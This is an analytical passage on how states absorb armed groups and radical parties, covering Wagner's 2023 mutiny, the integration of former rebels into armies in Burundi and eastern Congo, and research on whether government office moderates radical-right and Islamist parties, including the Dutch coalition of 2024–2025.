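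From late 2022 Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, accused Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, of withholding ammunition from his men. The defence ministry took over recruiting convicts in February 2023, which cut off Wagner's main supply of new soldiers. Wagner finished taking Bakhmut in May and began to withdraw, after which the state needed it much less.

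### The contracts and the mutiny

On 10 June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all "volunteer formations" to sign contracts with it by 1 July. The order would have given Wagner's fighters a clear legal status, which the government had avoided for nine years. It would also have made Shoigu their employer and left Prigozhin with little to command. He refused the next day. Putin then publicly supported the contracts, so Prigozhin could no longer hope that his personal connection with the president would protect him from the ministry.

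Late on 23 June Prigozhin claimed that the army had attacked a Wagner camp and announced a "march for justice" against the military leadership. By morning his men had occupied the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don with hardly any fighting, and another column was driving towards Moscow. It shot down several aircraft, killing at least 13 people. Most ground troops along the route neither joined the mutiny nor did much to stop it. This was the problem Paine describes, though the army's passivity didn't last long enough for Putin to lose power.

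Putin called the mutiny treason on television. No senior commander or politician publicly supported it. Prigozhin was leading between 8,000 and 25,000 men towards Moscow, which they probably could not have held. The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, arranged a deal that evening. Prigozhin turned his column round, the government dropped the charges, and his fighters could sign contracts, go home or move to Belarus.

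Five days later Putin received Prigozhin and his commanders in the Kremlin. He later told a Russian newspaper that he had offered to let them keep serving together under one of their own officers, Andrei Troshev. He said many of them nodded, but Prigozhin, who was sitting in front and couldn't see them, answered that they did not agree. Only Putin's version is public. If it is accurate, he was trying to keep the force and separate it from its leader.

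In July the defence ministry announced that Wagner had handed over more than 2,000 pieces of equipment. On 23 August, two months after the mutiny began, a plane carrying Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, crashed north of Moscow, killing everyone on board. Many people assume the state killed them, which the Kremlin denies. Two days after the crash, Putin ordered members of volunteer formations to swear an oath to Russia.

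The government then divided up what was left of Wagner. Some units joined the National Guard, and others moved to the Africa Corps, a defence ministry force that Soliman and Baldo describe as Wagner's successor. Wagner shrank to about 5,000 men by 2024 and withdrew from Mali in 2025, while the Africa Corps stayed. The Russian state therefore regained control and kept much of the foreign operation and many of the fighters, but only after an armed column had driven most of the way to Moscow in a day.

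### When the host tries to make its control real

A force can accept a superior on paper for years, because doing so requires little of it. Trouble came when the state tried to use the authority it already claimed. The clearest case is Wagner, which mutinied 13 days after the defence ministry's order and a week before its deadline. Turanshah was already the mamluks' lawful master, but trouble began when he started giving posts to his own men. Sudan's generals had agreed in principle to have one army, and they fell out over when to create it. In each case the force was about to lose the means of resisting, so it had a reason to act while it still could.

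Hamdok's fall in 2021 also fits the pattern, if the civilian government counts as the host and its audits as the attempt at control. Bashir's overthrow in April 2019 doesn't fit, because nobody was trying to discipline the RSF at the time. Hemedti abandoned Bashir because Bashir was losing. A force can therefore fail its host even when the host leaves it alone, which also gives the force time to grow stronger.

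Forces that submit quietly attract less attention than forces that revolt, which creates a selection effect. The Chechen unit Akhmat received the same order as Wagner and signed a contract on 12 June 2023 without trouble. It already answered to Ramzan Kadyrov, the Chechen leader, who had good reasons to stay on good terms with Putin. So an attempt to impose control doesn't cause a revolt by itself, and much depends on what the commander expects to lose.

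Neither Hemedti nor Prigozhin wanted to abolish the state. Lechner observes that forces like theirs describe power and legitimacy in terms of the state, unlike movements such as Islamic State. Prigozhin demanded the removal of two officials, and Hemedti presented himself as a protector of Sudan's transition. Moderating their aims would have done little good, because they wanted a high position in the existing order while keeping command of their own troops.

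The governments that won had weakened the force, or built up another one, before they ordered it to submit. Mahmud II had the support of the artillery. Russia's defence ministry had taken away Wagner's prison recruits, already held Bakhmut and controlled the ammunition supply. Sudan's army, by contrast, demanded that the Rapid Support Forces merge with it within two years, while the RSF was still recruiting and selling its own gold.

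## Former rebels in national armies: comparisons across civil wars

Hitler, the RSF and Wagner became famous because absorbing them ended badly. Their cases show how absorption can fail, but not how often, because they leave out the successes that drew little attention. Few people outside Mozambique remember that Renamo rebels joined the national army in the 1990s, since that army neither split nor seized power. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases studied differ systematically from those left out.

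Civil wars can be compared more fairly because researchers have compiled lists of how they ended. Some settlements planned for military integration, taking former rebels or militias into the national army. The political scientist Caroline Hartzell found such plans in nearly 40% of 128 civil war settlements between 1945 and 2006, according to Good Authority's *Uniting warring armies after a civil war sounds like a good idea*. These settlements can be compared with the others to see whether war returned less often after them.

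### Why a simple comparison can mislead

That test also has a selection effect, because governments and rebels don't choose integration at random. Suppose integration makes no difference to whether war returns. Of 100 settlements, half are easy, with a 10% chance of a new war, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Forty of the 100 include integration.

| Where the parties integrate | War returns with integration | War returns without it |
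|---|---|---|
| 30 easy cases, 10 hard ones | 20% | 37% |
| 10 easy cases, 30 hard ones | 40% | 23% |

Even if integrating former rebels into the army has no effect on the risk of war, it appears to cut that risk by almost half when it happens mostly in easy cases, and to raise it by about 70% when it happens mostly in hard ones. A researcher who can't tell easy cases from hard ones could therefore wrongly conclude that integration prevents war or that it makes war more likely.

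Both biases probably occur. Enemies who already trust each other a little, or are too exhausted to fight on, find it easier to merge their armies. But Hartzell found that international mediation was the best single predictor of military integration. Licklider (2013), in *Merging Competing Militaries after Civil Wars*, thinks it likely that outsiders get involved only in hard cases. Integration also usually follows a negotiated settlement, and wars that end in negotiated settlements have restarted more often than wars that one side won.

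Studies of merged armies may miss the most dangerous cases, those in which the merger never happened. Barbara Walter's *Designing Transitions from Civil War* counts 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. Combatants opened formal peace talks in 17 of them and carried out a successful settlement in only 8. *Civil War Termination* (2013) points out that negotiations often break down over military integration. In Rwanda, for example, the Arusha Accords of 1993 would have merged the Hutu government's army with the Tutsi-led rebels. Licklider argues that this provision was one important reason opponents rejected the accords after the president's assassination in 1994, when the civil war resumed and the genocide began.

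Governments also select among their own allies. In *Security Consolidation in the Aftermath of Civil War*, Bolte, Joo and Mukherjee (2021) argue that a government is more likely to break up a militia that fought on the winning side when a salient ethnic difference separates it from the ruling elite, because neither is sure of the other's intentions. If so, the militias that end up in the army tend to be ones the rulers already trusted, and their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the rest would have behaved.

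### What the statistical studies found

Early statistical work was encouraging. Matthew Hoddie and Caroline Hartzell found in 2003 that civil war was less likely to return after a negotiated settlement if the parties had carried out their plans for military integration. In a related study of 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, they found that peace tended to last longer when the settlement divided more kinds of power (political, territorial, military and economic).

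These results are hard to interpret. Merging two armies takes years, and a return to war stops the merger. Completed integration will therefore be correlated with peace even if it doesn't help cause it. The count of power-sharing provisions avoids this problem because it is based on what the parties signed, but parties who sign more provisions may have been more committed to peace from the start. The count also doesn't isolate the effect of military integration.

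Glassmyer and Sambanis (2008), in *Rebel-Military Integration and Civil War Termination*, made the first systematic study of agreements to bring former rebels into national armies. More than a third of civil wars restart within a few years, and they suspected that this was due to the commitment problem, in which rebels who disarm can no longer make the government keep its word. Putting former rebels in the army should help by giving both sides more to lose if they break the deal. But once they accounted for other factors, such as power-sharing agreements, they found that integration had no significant effect on peace in the short or long term.

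They blamed this partly on agreements that were badly designed or never fully carried out. They also concluded that integration works more by giving former fighters jobs than by making them feel secure. But as Licklider observed, armies usually have to shrink after a civil war, so they can offer those jobs to relatively few people.

Integration may help prevent new wars even though no significant effect was found. Hartzell's 128 settlements divide into roughly 51 that include integration and 77 that don't. If integration reduced the chance of a new war from 33% to 20%, a comparison of groups that size would still fall short of the usual standard of statistical significance about six times in ten. Controlling for power-sharing may also hide some of the benefit. If having former rebels in the army makes a government honour its other promises to them, part of the apparent effect of power-sharing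 is due to integration.

"Integration" also covers very different arrangements. Margit Bussmann, who studied 77 post-conflict societies, found that civil war was more likely to return if rebel forces stayed separate during the merger or if the military played an important role in the economy. Both were true of Sudan's RSF, which kept its own command and sold its own gold. But mistrust could explain part of the link between separate forces and renewed war, because a rebel leader who expects another war has reason to keep his men together.

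### Eleven merged armies

Because the statistical findings conflicted, Licklider recruited specialists to examine eleven countries in detail. Krebs and Licklider (2016), in *Misplaced Faith in Military Integration after Civil War*, used these cases to argue that outsiders should stop promoting military integration, although at first sight the cases suggest the opposite. Burundi, Lebanon and Mozambique integrated their armies substantially and stayed fairly peaceful. In the Philippines, Rwanda, Sudan and Zimbabwe, integration was shallow and serious violence resumed. Bosnia-Herzegovina, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Sierra Leone and South Africa had mixed levels of integration and something close to lasting peace.

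Krebs and Licklider think that the same political conditions produced both the integration and the peace. Battlefield stalemate and exhaustion made Burundians and Mozambicans willing to stop fighting, and therefore to share an army. In the Philippines, the Moro National Liberation Front made peace because it was losing. It was too weak to obtain much integration, and a rival Moro group continued the war. Sudan's first north–south civil war ended in 1972, and its second began in 1983 after President Gaafar Nimeiri tried to deepen the integration of former southern rebels. A battalion of them at Bor mutinied that year when the government ordered it north.

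Integration might still have helped in ways that comparing outcomes can't reveal, so the project asked its specialists about five possible mechanisms. Integration could prove that leaders were sincere, protect people from attack, employ fighters who might otherwise join a new rebellion, give the country a symbol of unity or build trust through successful bargaining. Only the symbolic effect received even a few endorsements. *The Missing Link(s) Between Military Integration and Civil War Resumption* (2017), Licklider's account of the exercise for Sustainable Security, calls that effect perhaps the most difficult to observe. Asking specialists whether a mechanism was present is also a weak test of whether it caused peace.

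Licklider's sample is also limited. He started with a list of 22 countries and used the eleven for which he could find willing authors. All eleven tried integration, so the study includes no countries that settled a war without it.

Which mergers count as successes also depends on how success is defined. Licklider's 2013 paper judged merged armies mainly by how well they worked, and called Rwanda a major success and the DRC a total failure. The 2016 brief, which looked at whether violence returned, classed Rwanda as a failure and the DRC as approximately at peace, even though absorbed rebels there had mutinied and captured a major city in 2012. With only eleven countries in the set, reclassifying one can noticeably change the pattern.

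Krebs and Licklider also warn that integration can do harm, because a strong army in a weak state may dominate politics. Their article *United They Fall* concludes that pressing integration on reluctant local forces is unwise and unethical. Licklider accepts, however, that foreign help can be useful when local leaders want integration, and gives Burundi as an example. Bussmann's finding suggests that how armies merge may matter more than whether an agreement mentions merging, which is a practical reason to avoid a blanket verdict on integration.

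Ordinary soldiers caused surprisingly little trouble. None of the eleven armies collapsed because former enemies attacked one another, and training produced little or no violence. Most recruits had volunteered and knew they had to get along, so they weren't typical of all former fighters. After Rwanda's civil war, the victorious army took in about 50,000 former enemy soldiers and people involved in the genocide, who went through intensive discussions of the past in a programme called *ingando*. The serious threats came from politicians and commanders. In Zimbabwe, political leaders reversed the integration and used the army against domestic opponents.

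Elites can also lose control without a return to war. In Zimbabwe, South Africa and Burundi, former rebels won elections and took over the government that was supposed to absorb them. A study of whether war returned would count these cases as successes. The result was reasonable for most citizens, and avoiding another war may well have been worth far more to them than preserving the old elite.

### The danger of keeping rivals out

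If integration doesn't clearly prevent war, a ruler might decide that excluding armed rivals is safer. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) asks why so many African rulers exclude ethnic groups despite the risk of civil war. He argues that leaders who share control of the army and police face another version of the commitment problem, because each could use his men to seize power and none can credibly promise not to.

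A ruler and his rivals protect themselves by building personal networks in the security forces. Each network looks to the others like preparation for a coup, so they strengthen their own. Eventually the ruler may expel a rival and much of the rival's ethnic group, accepting a higher risk of rebellion to reduce the risk of a coup.

Bringing a new group into government can also make a ruler's existing allies dangerous. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, explains in its note on Roessler's later book that inclusion leaves less for each existing coalition member. The ruler may therefore face a coup by old allies who have lost money or influence to the newcomers, even if the newcomers are loyal.

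A ruler afraid of losing power can rationally exclude a rival from government even when doing so is terrible for the population. Suppose a rival inside the government has a 6% chance of attempting a coup each year, and half of such attempts succeed. Outside the government, he has a 10% chance of starting a rebellion each year, but only one rebellion in ten succeeds. Excluding him cuts the ruler's annual risk of losing power to him from 3% to 1%, but exposes the country to a 10% chance of a new civil war each year.

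Laurent-Désiré Kabila came to power in Congo in 1997 with the help of Rwandan troops and Congolese Tutsi fighters, and a Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, served as chief of staff of Congo's army. Kabila had good reason to fear a coup by people who commanded his soldiers, and in July 1998 he tried to prevent one by dismissing Kabarebe and ordering the Rwandans home. Troops in the east mutinied within days, and Rwanda sent its army back in. The resulting war drew in several other African states and officially lasted until 2003.

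In *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, Roessler (2016) argues that whether a ruler shares power depends on how strong each side is. He finds that when the government and its challengers are both strong, power-sharing is more common, rebellion is less likely and a coup is more likely. Some of the extra coups may therefore occur because rulers let in the rivals who were already most capable of seizing power.

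### Burundi: sharing an army by quota

Burundi's civil war began in 1993 and killed about 300,000 people. The Tutsi minority, roughly a seventh of the population, dominated the army, while most of the rebels were Hutu. Under peace agreements signed in 2000 and 2003, no ethnic group could make up more than half of the new force. The main rebel movement, the CNDD-FDD, got 40% of the officer posts. Licklider notes that simple formulas like these often worked better than shares tied to disputable population figures.

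The army also had too many soldiers, and many had to leave. In *Perils or Promise of Ethnic Integration* (2013), the political scientist Cyrus Samii used these departures to test two opposing predictions about prejudice. Some social psychologists expect people who work together to lose their prejudices, while many political scientists fear that ethnic quotas keep everyone thinking about ethnicity.

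Comparing soldiers who stayed with those who left would not isolate the effect of serving in the mixed army, because tolerant soldiers might be more willing to serve with former enemies. But retirement rules forced men out according to their age. Soldiers just over and just under the age limit should have had similar attitudes before the merger, yet only the younger ones were likely to serve in the mixed army. Samii compared men near the limit to separate the effect of serving from the effect of wanting to serve. Researchers interviewed men from the old government army in the summer of 2007. They chose the retired ones at random, in several stages, from lists of people registered for reintegration benefits, according to the study's sampling appendix.

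Samii found that serving in the integrated army reduced prejudiced behaviour, with no sign that it made ethnicity more prominent in soldiers' minds. Age rather than attitude largely determined who stayed and who retired, so this is stronger evidence of moderation than a newcomer behaving well when he has a reason to. However, retired soldiers also lost their military income and routine, so some of the difference could come from losing a job rather than from having less contact with former enemies.

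For a government that absorbs rebels, the larger limitation is that Samii measured the attitudes of soldiers already in the army, not those of the rebels who joined it. His result doesn't show that rebel commanders will give up their ambitions. Less prejudice also doesn't necessarily mean less willingness to join a coup.

Good Authority warns that an army's condition a year after integration doesn't show how cohesive it will be in ten years or in a national crisis. Burundi's army faced its hardest test about a decade after it was formed. The CNDD-FDD won the 2005 election, its leader, Pierre Nkurunziza, became president, and the new army defeated the remaining armed opposition. In May 2015, after Nkurunziza decided to seek a third term, Godefroid Niyombare, a Hutu general who had also fought in the CNDD-FDD, attempted a coup. It failed within two days, and the army did not divide into Hutu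 and Tutsi camps. The government then purged many officers from the old army.

### Eastern Congo: from the CNDP to M23

Congo also tried to mix former enemies in one army when its war ended in 2003. The government sent soldiers to centres where instructors were supposed to break up the old units, retrain the men and post them elsewhere. Laurent Nkunda, a Tutsi general from a Rwandan-backed rebel movement, refused his post in the new army. In 2006 he founded the National Congress for the Defence of the People (CNDP) in the eastern province of North Kivu, saying it would protect Congolese Tutsi from hostile militias.

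The government tried a weaker arrangement with Nkunda in 2007. His troops joined mixed brigades but stayed in North Kivu, close to their commanders and supporters. The arrangement collapsed within months and left Nkunda stronger. In late 2008 his forces advanced to the edge of Goma, the provincial capital, and the army could not stop them. Licklider argues that Congolese leaders had deliberately ruined the integrated army because they did not want a strong central force. If he is right, they helped create the military weakness that left them with so little bargaining power.

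In January 2009 the presidents of Congo and Rwanda made a deal. Rwanda arrested Nkunda, and his chief of staff, Bosco Ntaganda, announced that the CNDP would join the national army. Several thousand fighters did so within weeks, and a formal agreement followed on 23 March. Ntaganda became an army general even though the International Criminal Court wanted him for war crimes.

The terms differed from Burundi's in almost every way that could affect control.

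| | Burundi, from 2003 | CNDP, from 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Former enemies served together | Many fighters stayed together in the Kivus |
| Command | Both sides shared posts under agreed quotas | Ntaganda kept a parallel chain of command |
| Income | Mainly army pay | Army pay, plus illegal taxes and mineral smuggling |
| Political future | Rebels could expect to win elections | A small party with little hope of national power |
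| Foreign involvement | Regional mediators and peacekeepers | Rwanda, which had backed the CNDP, brokered the deal |

The Congolese government gained the formal right to command and transfer the former rebels, but their officers refused to leave the Kivus, kept weapons hidden there and ran many of the army's local operations. The government couldn't rely on reports from the region because many of the people who should have reported the problem belonged to Ntaganda's network. Cutting off army pay would have had little effect, since his officers had other income.

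In early 2012 the government tried to send former CNDP officers to other parts of the country. Foreign governments were also demanding Ntaganda's arrest, and in April President Joseph Kabila, Laurent-Désiré's son, said Ntaganda should stand trial in Congo. Hundreds of soldiers deserted. In May some of the mutineers formed a movement named M23 after the date of the 2009 agreement, and accused the government of breaking its terms. As with Wagner, the men rebelled when the state was about to use legal powers it already had.

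M23 captured Goma in November 2012 and held it for about eleven days. UN investigators reported that Rwanda had supplied and supported the mutineers, which Rwanda denied. Congolese troops and a special UN brigade defeated M23 a year later, but it began fighting again in 2021 and retook Goma in January 2025.

The comparison with Burundi doesn't prove that Congo should have dispersed the rebels too, because two cases can't show which difference mattered most. Rwanda's support alone might have been enough to make another rebellion possible. The CNDP had also spent years governing its own territory in North Kivu. *Insurgent Armies*, a study of rebels who win civil wars, finds that commanders are more obedient afterwards if intense threats during the war kept them moving and made it harder to build a local base. The CNDP had not won its war, but its commanders had the kind of local base that makes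 disobedience easier.

The Burundian rebels could give up separate units because they had other protection. They held a large share of the officer posts, and most voters belonged to the ethnic group they claimed to represent. The CNDP spoke mainly for a small minority with many armed enemies nearby, so its commanders had more to fear from having their troops dispersed across the army, and more reason to refuse. A stronger Congolese government might have insisted on dispersal, but the government absorbed the CNDP largely because it had just failed to defeat it.

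## Radical parties in government: does office moderate them?

Burundi and Congo absorbed rebels who had their own troops. In most democracies, the newcomer is a radical party with seats in parliament and no soldiers. The other parties can govern with it or refuse to. Politicians who bring it into government often count on the inclusion-moderation hypothesis, the claim that radical parties become more moderate when they can take part in elections and government.

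Researchers have tested this claim mostly on Islamist parties in the Middle East and radical right parties in Europe. The European parties want much less immigration and are usually populist, claiming to speak for a united people against a corrupt elite. Unlike the fascist movements of the 1920s and 1930s, they have no private armies, and Vittori (2021), in *Threat or Corrective?*, notes that populist parties take part in elections and don't mean to overthrow democratic institutions as such. Their record can therefore show whether office changes a party's aims and how sharing power affects its partners, but not whether a cabinet could restrain a party whose members were killing opponents.

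### How office might change a party

Elections are the simplest reason to expect moderation. A party that wants to grow has to attract people who dislike its more extreme positions, so it may drop some of those positions. But this works only if the party can win more votes in the centre than it loses at the extreme. In *Avoiding the mainstream*, Akkerman, de Lange and Rooduijn (2016) find that radical right parties have learned that watering down their programme loses them votes.

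The duties of governing should also moderate a radical party. Ministers must pass a budget, obey the courts and answer for hospitals and trains, which leaves less room for slogans. A party can escape some of this pressure by blaming its partners or keeping its leader out of the cabinet. Bargaining should moderate it too, because a party without a majority has to make concessions to get anything, though it may concede only what it cares about least.

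Finally, politicians who work with their opponents every week may learn to trust them, or come to believe in compromises they first accepted as a tactic. Such learning would change the party's goals. The effects of elections, responsibility and bargaining should fade once the party is back in opposition, because they change only its incentives.

### Changed behaviour and changed aims

The idea that political participation moderates radical parties owes much of its appeal to European history, in which socialist and Catholic parties entered parliaments expecting quick gains and ended up compromising on their original aims. *Can Islamists Become Moderates?* (Schwedler 2011) reviews research on whether Islamist parties do the same. Nearly all the researchers agree that these parties adjust their tactics and language when this gives them a way into politics. Schwedler doubts that their beliefs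 then change almost automatically, as many writers had assumed, because a party can take part in elections for purely strategic reasons and keep its radical aims.

Her own research compared two parties in the 1990s that both had good reasons to cooperate with secular rivals. Jordan's Islamic Action Front came to work routinely with leftists and liberals and grew more tolerant of other views, while Yemen's Islah party as a whole did not. The Jordanian party had debated at length whether Islam could justify taking part in pluralist politics. It put its positions to a vote, and the losers accepted the results. Islah was more divided and never had that debate. But Janine Clark found that even in Jordan, many Islamists would not discuss with other parties any issue that Islamic law fully addressed.

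The debates may have been a sign of moderation rather than its cause. Michaelle Browers argues that these processes need moderates at the start, so a party that seems to be changing its views may only be hearing from members who were already moderate. Carrie Wickham's study of Egypt's Wasat party, a breakaway from the Muslim Brotherhood, offers more direct evidence of learning because she compared people's views with their earlier statements. But Schwedler finds the evidence compelling for only two individuals. She adds that people can also learn radicalism, for instance from a regime that has no real intention of democratizing.

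The choice of subjects probably also makes the hypothesis look stronger than it is. Foreign researchers can most easily reach a party's more liberal members, often in the capital, and few of the groups they study had ever tried to overthrow a government by force. Omar Ashour, however, studied armed groups in Egypt and Algeria, and found that those that gave up violence did so under a combination of state repression, inducements, contact with outsiders, and leaders with enough standing to justify the change. If he is right, inclusion and coercion can work together, and a host that offers only inclusion may get less moderation.

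Turkey once seemed a convincing example of the hypothesis, according to Observatoire Turquie. Islamist politicians dropped their confrontational positions and took office in 2002 as reformers. But Schwedler suggests that Turkey looks more like a case of exclusion leading to moderation, because the army had repeatedly intervened against Islamists when they grew strong. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government later jailed opponents and journalists and replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. This doesn't prove that he was insincere in 2002, because by the time of this crackdown his party had also broken the army's political power, which had been one of the party's main reasons for restraint.

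### The radical right in western Europe

In some Western European countries, mainstream parties have governed with the radical right, while in others they have maintained a cordon sanitaire, an agreement never to cooperate with it. In a 2007 paper, Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug compared ten anti-immigration parties at several points in time, based on where voters placed them on a left–right scale. Parties that the mainstream treated as normal became more moderate, while those it shunned stayed extreme. Experts' placements gave similar results, with a gap of just over one point between the two groups.

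A selection effect weakens this evidence for inclusion, because mainstream parties choose which parties to shun. *Parties beyond the pale*, which covers 31 anti-immigration parties, finds that a party's size and ideology largely explain this choice. Mainstream parties tend to ostracise a party that they don't need and can portray as unacceptable. A party that would have stayed extreme anyway is therefore more likely to be ostracised. *Pariahs or partners?* looks specifically at policies on immigration and integration. It finds that ostracised parties again changed little, but it finds no evidence that ostracism kept them from changing.

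*Moderation of Radical Right-wing Populist Parties in Western European Governments* (Capaul and Ewert 2021) is among the other comparisons that concentrate on parties in government. Between the turn of the century and 2016, radical right parties joined or formally supported 16 coalitions. Akkerman and colleagues combined statistical comparisons with case studies and found that these parties hardly compromised on immigration, Islam, law and order or European integration, and did not tone down their rhetoric. Their conduct in parliament did improve, and most became reliable partners who followed the rules. The improvement ended when they returned to opposition, as one would expect if office had changed their incentives but not their aims.

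Radical right parties avoided compromise partly by accepting their partners' economic reforms in return for tougher immigration rules, so each side got what it cared about most. Some coalition agreements also left out Islam, which allowed the Danish People's Party and Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom (PVV) in the Netherlands to keep campaigning against it. There were exceptions, such as the Finns Party, which had campaigned against the European Union but accepted a bailout of Greece when it took office in 2015.

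Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ) moderated for a time. When it joined a conservative-led government in 2000, it dropped its opposition to European integration and distanced itself from Nazism, and immigration policy changed little. The conservative chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, had promised to "tame the dragon". But the party's support slumped, its members rebelled, and it split in 2005. One part stayed in government under a new name, while the other went into opposition and radicalised. At the next election, most of the party's voters chose the radicalised part over the one that had stayed in government.

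Research on political language also finds that office has uneven effects. In *Less populist in power*, Schwörer (2021) coded 1,210 Facebook posts by populist parties in Italy, Spain, Austria and New Zealand, and found that in power they attacked elites as much as before but chose different targets. In *Populists in power*, Tzelgov and Wilson (2026) studied Israeli legislators' tweets from 2015 to 2022. Members of governing coalitions generally used less populist language, but radical right backbenchers sounded much like those in opposition. Coalition partners who judge such a party by its ministers may therefore get too favourable an impression of it.

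Left-wing populists may be easier to moderate than right-wing ones. Campo and Bourne (2026), in *Stylistic populist moderation*, find that Spain's Podemos and Italy's Five Star Movement, which is not a right-wing party, moderated their style as they moved from outsiders to government. Italy's right-wing Lega gave mixed results, and Spain's right-wing Vox radicalised even while governing at regional level. With only four parties, other differences between them could explain this. The Loop's *Do European left-wing populists in government become more moderate?* warns that moderation may be a condition of joining a government, not an effect of it. If parties moderate in advance to look trustworthy, comparing their conduct before and after they take office will miss the change. Such early moderation would count in favour of inclusion, although a party that wants to deceive its future partners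 also has reason to tone itself down.

### Junior partners and heads of government

A mainstream party that governs with a radical junior partner keeps the post of prime minister and can usually have the partner's ministers dismissed. If the radical leader heads the government, as Hitler did, he controls the agenda and most appointments, and his partners can do little except leave.

Austria shows both the danger of a radical junior partner and the value of being able to dismiss one. The FPÖ returned to government in 2017, and its minister Herbert Kickl took over the interior ministry, which controls the police. The ministry supplied witnesses to prosecutors, who ordered a police raid on the domestic intelligence agency. A court later found most of the searches unlawful. In May 2019 a secretly filmed video showed the FPÖ's leader offering state contracts to a woman he believed was a Russian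 oligarch's niece. The conservative chancellor, Sebastian Kurz, had the president dismiss Kickl, the FPÖ's other ministers left, and nobody resisted. In this case the conservatives were right to believe they could remove their partner. But in 2024 the FPÖ came first in a national election with 29% of the vote, and talks on a government led by Kickl failed partly because both sides wanted the interior ministry.

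Vittori tested whether a populist party's role affects democratic quality. He looked for sudden breaks in ten measures of that quality across 19 European countries from 1991 to 2019. His counts give the following number of downward breaks per country per year.

| Period | Populists in government or supporting it | No populists involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2009 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

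Over the whole period, downward breaks were about three times as frequent with populists involved. Much of that difference arises because populists governed mainly after 2010, when breaks were common everywhere. The gap before 2010 looks very large but is based on only nine breaks.

Vittori's regressions, which control for factors such as national income and unemployment, still show lower scores with populists in government, by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both checks on government and freedom of expression. Populist parties that only supported a government from outside made no detectable difference to the main measures. Major partners did worse than junior ones on civil liberties, freedom of expression and checks on government, but the two were hard to tell apart on several other measures. So whether a populist party gets ministries at all matters a good deal, but how much more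 harm it does by leading the government is less certain.

Juon and Bochsler (2020), in *Hurricane or fresh breeze?*, studied 53 established democracies between 1990 and 2016. They found that populists increased political participation and representation, especially when in opposition and on the left, but weakened institutional safeguards such as the rule of law and the openness of government. This supports letting populist parties compete freely while keeping them out of ministries, an option people overlook when they treat inclusion as a single choice. The evidence is still limited, since *Populists in opposition* counts only five studies that explicitly test whether being in government or opposition changes a populist party's effect on democracy.

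*Now the People Rule* finds that the quality of elections and civil liberties declines more under heads of government whose rhetoric is more populist. Many such leaders did not depend on a mainstream partner that could have kept them out of office. *Arrived in power and yet still disgruntled* describes the then-ruling parties of Hungary and Poland as former mainstream parties that had radicalised. A cordon sanitaire against outsider parties does not protect against a mainstream party that radicalises.

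### When the mainstream moves instead

Absorbing an outside group can change the institution as well as the group, as Selznick found at the Tennessee Valley Authority. The Danish People's Party held no ministries, but its reliable support for minority governments allowed it to reshape Denmark's immigration laws. Even the Social Democrats voted for its former leader, Pia Kjærsgaard, as speaker of parliament.

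Tarik Abou-Chadi and Werner Krause tested whether the radical right's success changes mainstream parties' positions or whether public opinion drives both. They compared elections in which a radical right party barely cleared the threshold for entering parliament with elections in which it barely missed, since public opinion should be about the same in both. Mainstream parties moved further towards the radical right's positions when it got in, so its success seems to have caused some of the shift. Data on 11 western European democracies between 2002 and 2019 show a similar response on cultural issues generally, mostly among conservative parties.

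Excluding a radical party from government doesn't stop it from influencing policy. Whether that influence is harmful depends partly on the policy. Parties in a democracy are supposed to respond to voters, and a stricter immigration law is not an attack on the constitution. It is more worrying when a mainstream party also drops its objections to what the radical party might do to courts or the press, since those objections were part of the reason for supervising it.

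Marini (2026), in *Public perceptions of populist radical parties in government*, explains that including a radical party in government gives its views some legitimacy, so voters may come to see it as more moderate. The party could then gain the electoral benefit of appearing moderate without changing its programme.

### The Dutch coalition of 2024–2025

Dutch politicians had already tried a limited form of inclusion when Wilders supported a minority cabinet from 2010. He brought it down in 2012 over budget cuts, and the conservative-liberal VVD then refused to govern with him. The VVD dropped that refusal a few months before the November 2023 election, which may have made voters less worried that a vote for Wilders would be wasted. His party, the PVV, came first with 37 of 150 seats.

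In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders's PVV formed a coalition with the VVD, the centrist New Social Contract (NSC) and a farmers' party, the BBB. The partners had real safeguards. They refused to make Wilders prime minister and gave the post to Dick Schoof, a civil servant without a party. The PVV supplied 37 of the coalition's 88 seats, so it could not pass laws alone, and either the VVD or NSC could end the majority by leaving. Outnumbering the PVV and staying united both worked in 2024, when its asylum minister wanted to suspend parts of the asylum law by emergency decree. NSC objected, and the cabinet settled for ordinary legislation.

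The partners had less success with moderation. On 3 June 2025, 11 months after the ministers took office, Wilders withdrew because the other parties would not support his asylum plans (Dutch News' *Right-wing Dutch cabinet collapses after just 11 months* (2025)). He had stayed in parliament throughout, so he never had to run a ministry. Schoof later complained that the four party leaders had been "sparing in what they gave each other" (NL Times' *Outgoing PM Dick Schoof reflects final cabinet meeting collapse inevitable* (2026)). The cabinet's early collapse was an extreme case of a common problem. Sophie Suda's analysis of 368 cabinets in 26 European countries found that coalitions with populists fail sooner than others (described in the University of Basel's *Increased risk*).

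The PVV's structure also made it hard for the party to learn. Kruyt and de Vries, writing for a refugee-rights network, point out that it has no internal democracy and that Wilders is its only formal member. If parties change their aims through internal argument and voting, as Schwedler found in Jordan, the PVV can change its aims only when Wilders changes his.

This coalition would probably count as a failure of moderation in a study of rhetoric or policy positions, and as an early collapse in a study of cabinet survival, but a study of democratic breakdown would find very little. *Prime Minister Schoof tenders government's resignation* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) records that the PVV's ministers resigned. The rest of the cabinet stayed on as caretakers, and the country held an election in October. Germany in 1933 went very differently, but the PVV had no means of staying in power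 by force, so the peaceful ending is weak evidence of how the safeguards would have held against a party that did.

The PVV lost 11 seats in that election, according to *2025 Dutch general election*. Supporters of inclusion could argue that voters may have left because they had seen it fail in office. But two other hard-right parties, JA21 and Forum for Democracy, gained 12 seats between them, so the three together went from 41 seats to 42. NSC, the partner that had done most to restrain the PVV, lost all 20 of its seats. If restraining a radical partner loses a party this many seats, the next moderate party may be less willing to do it.

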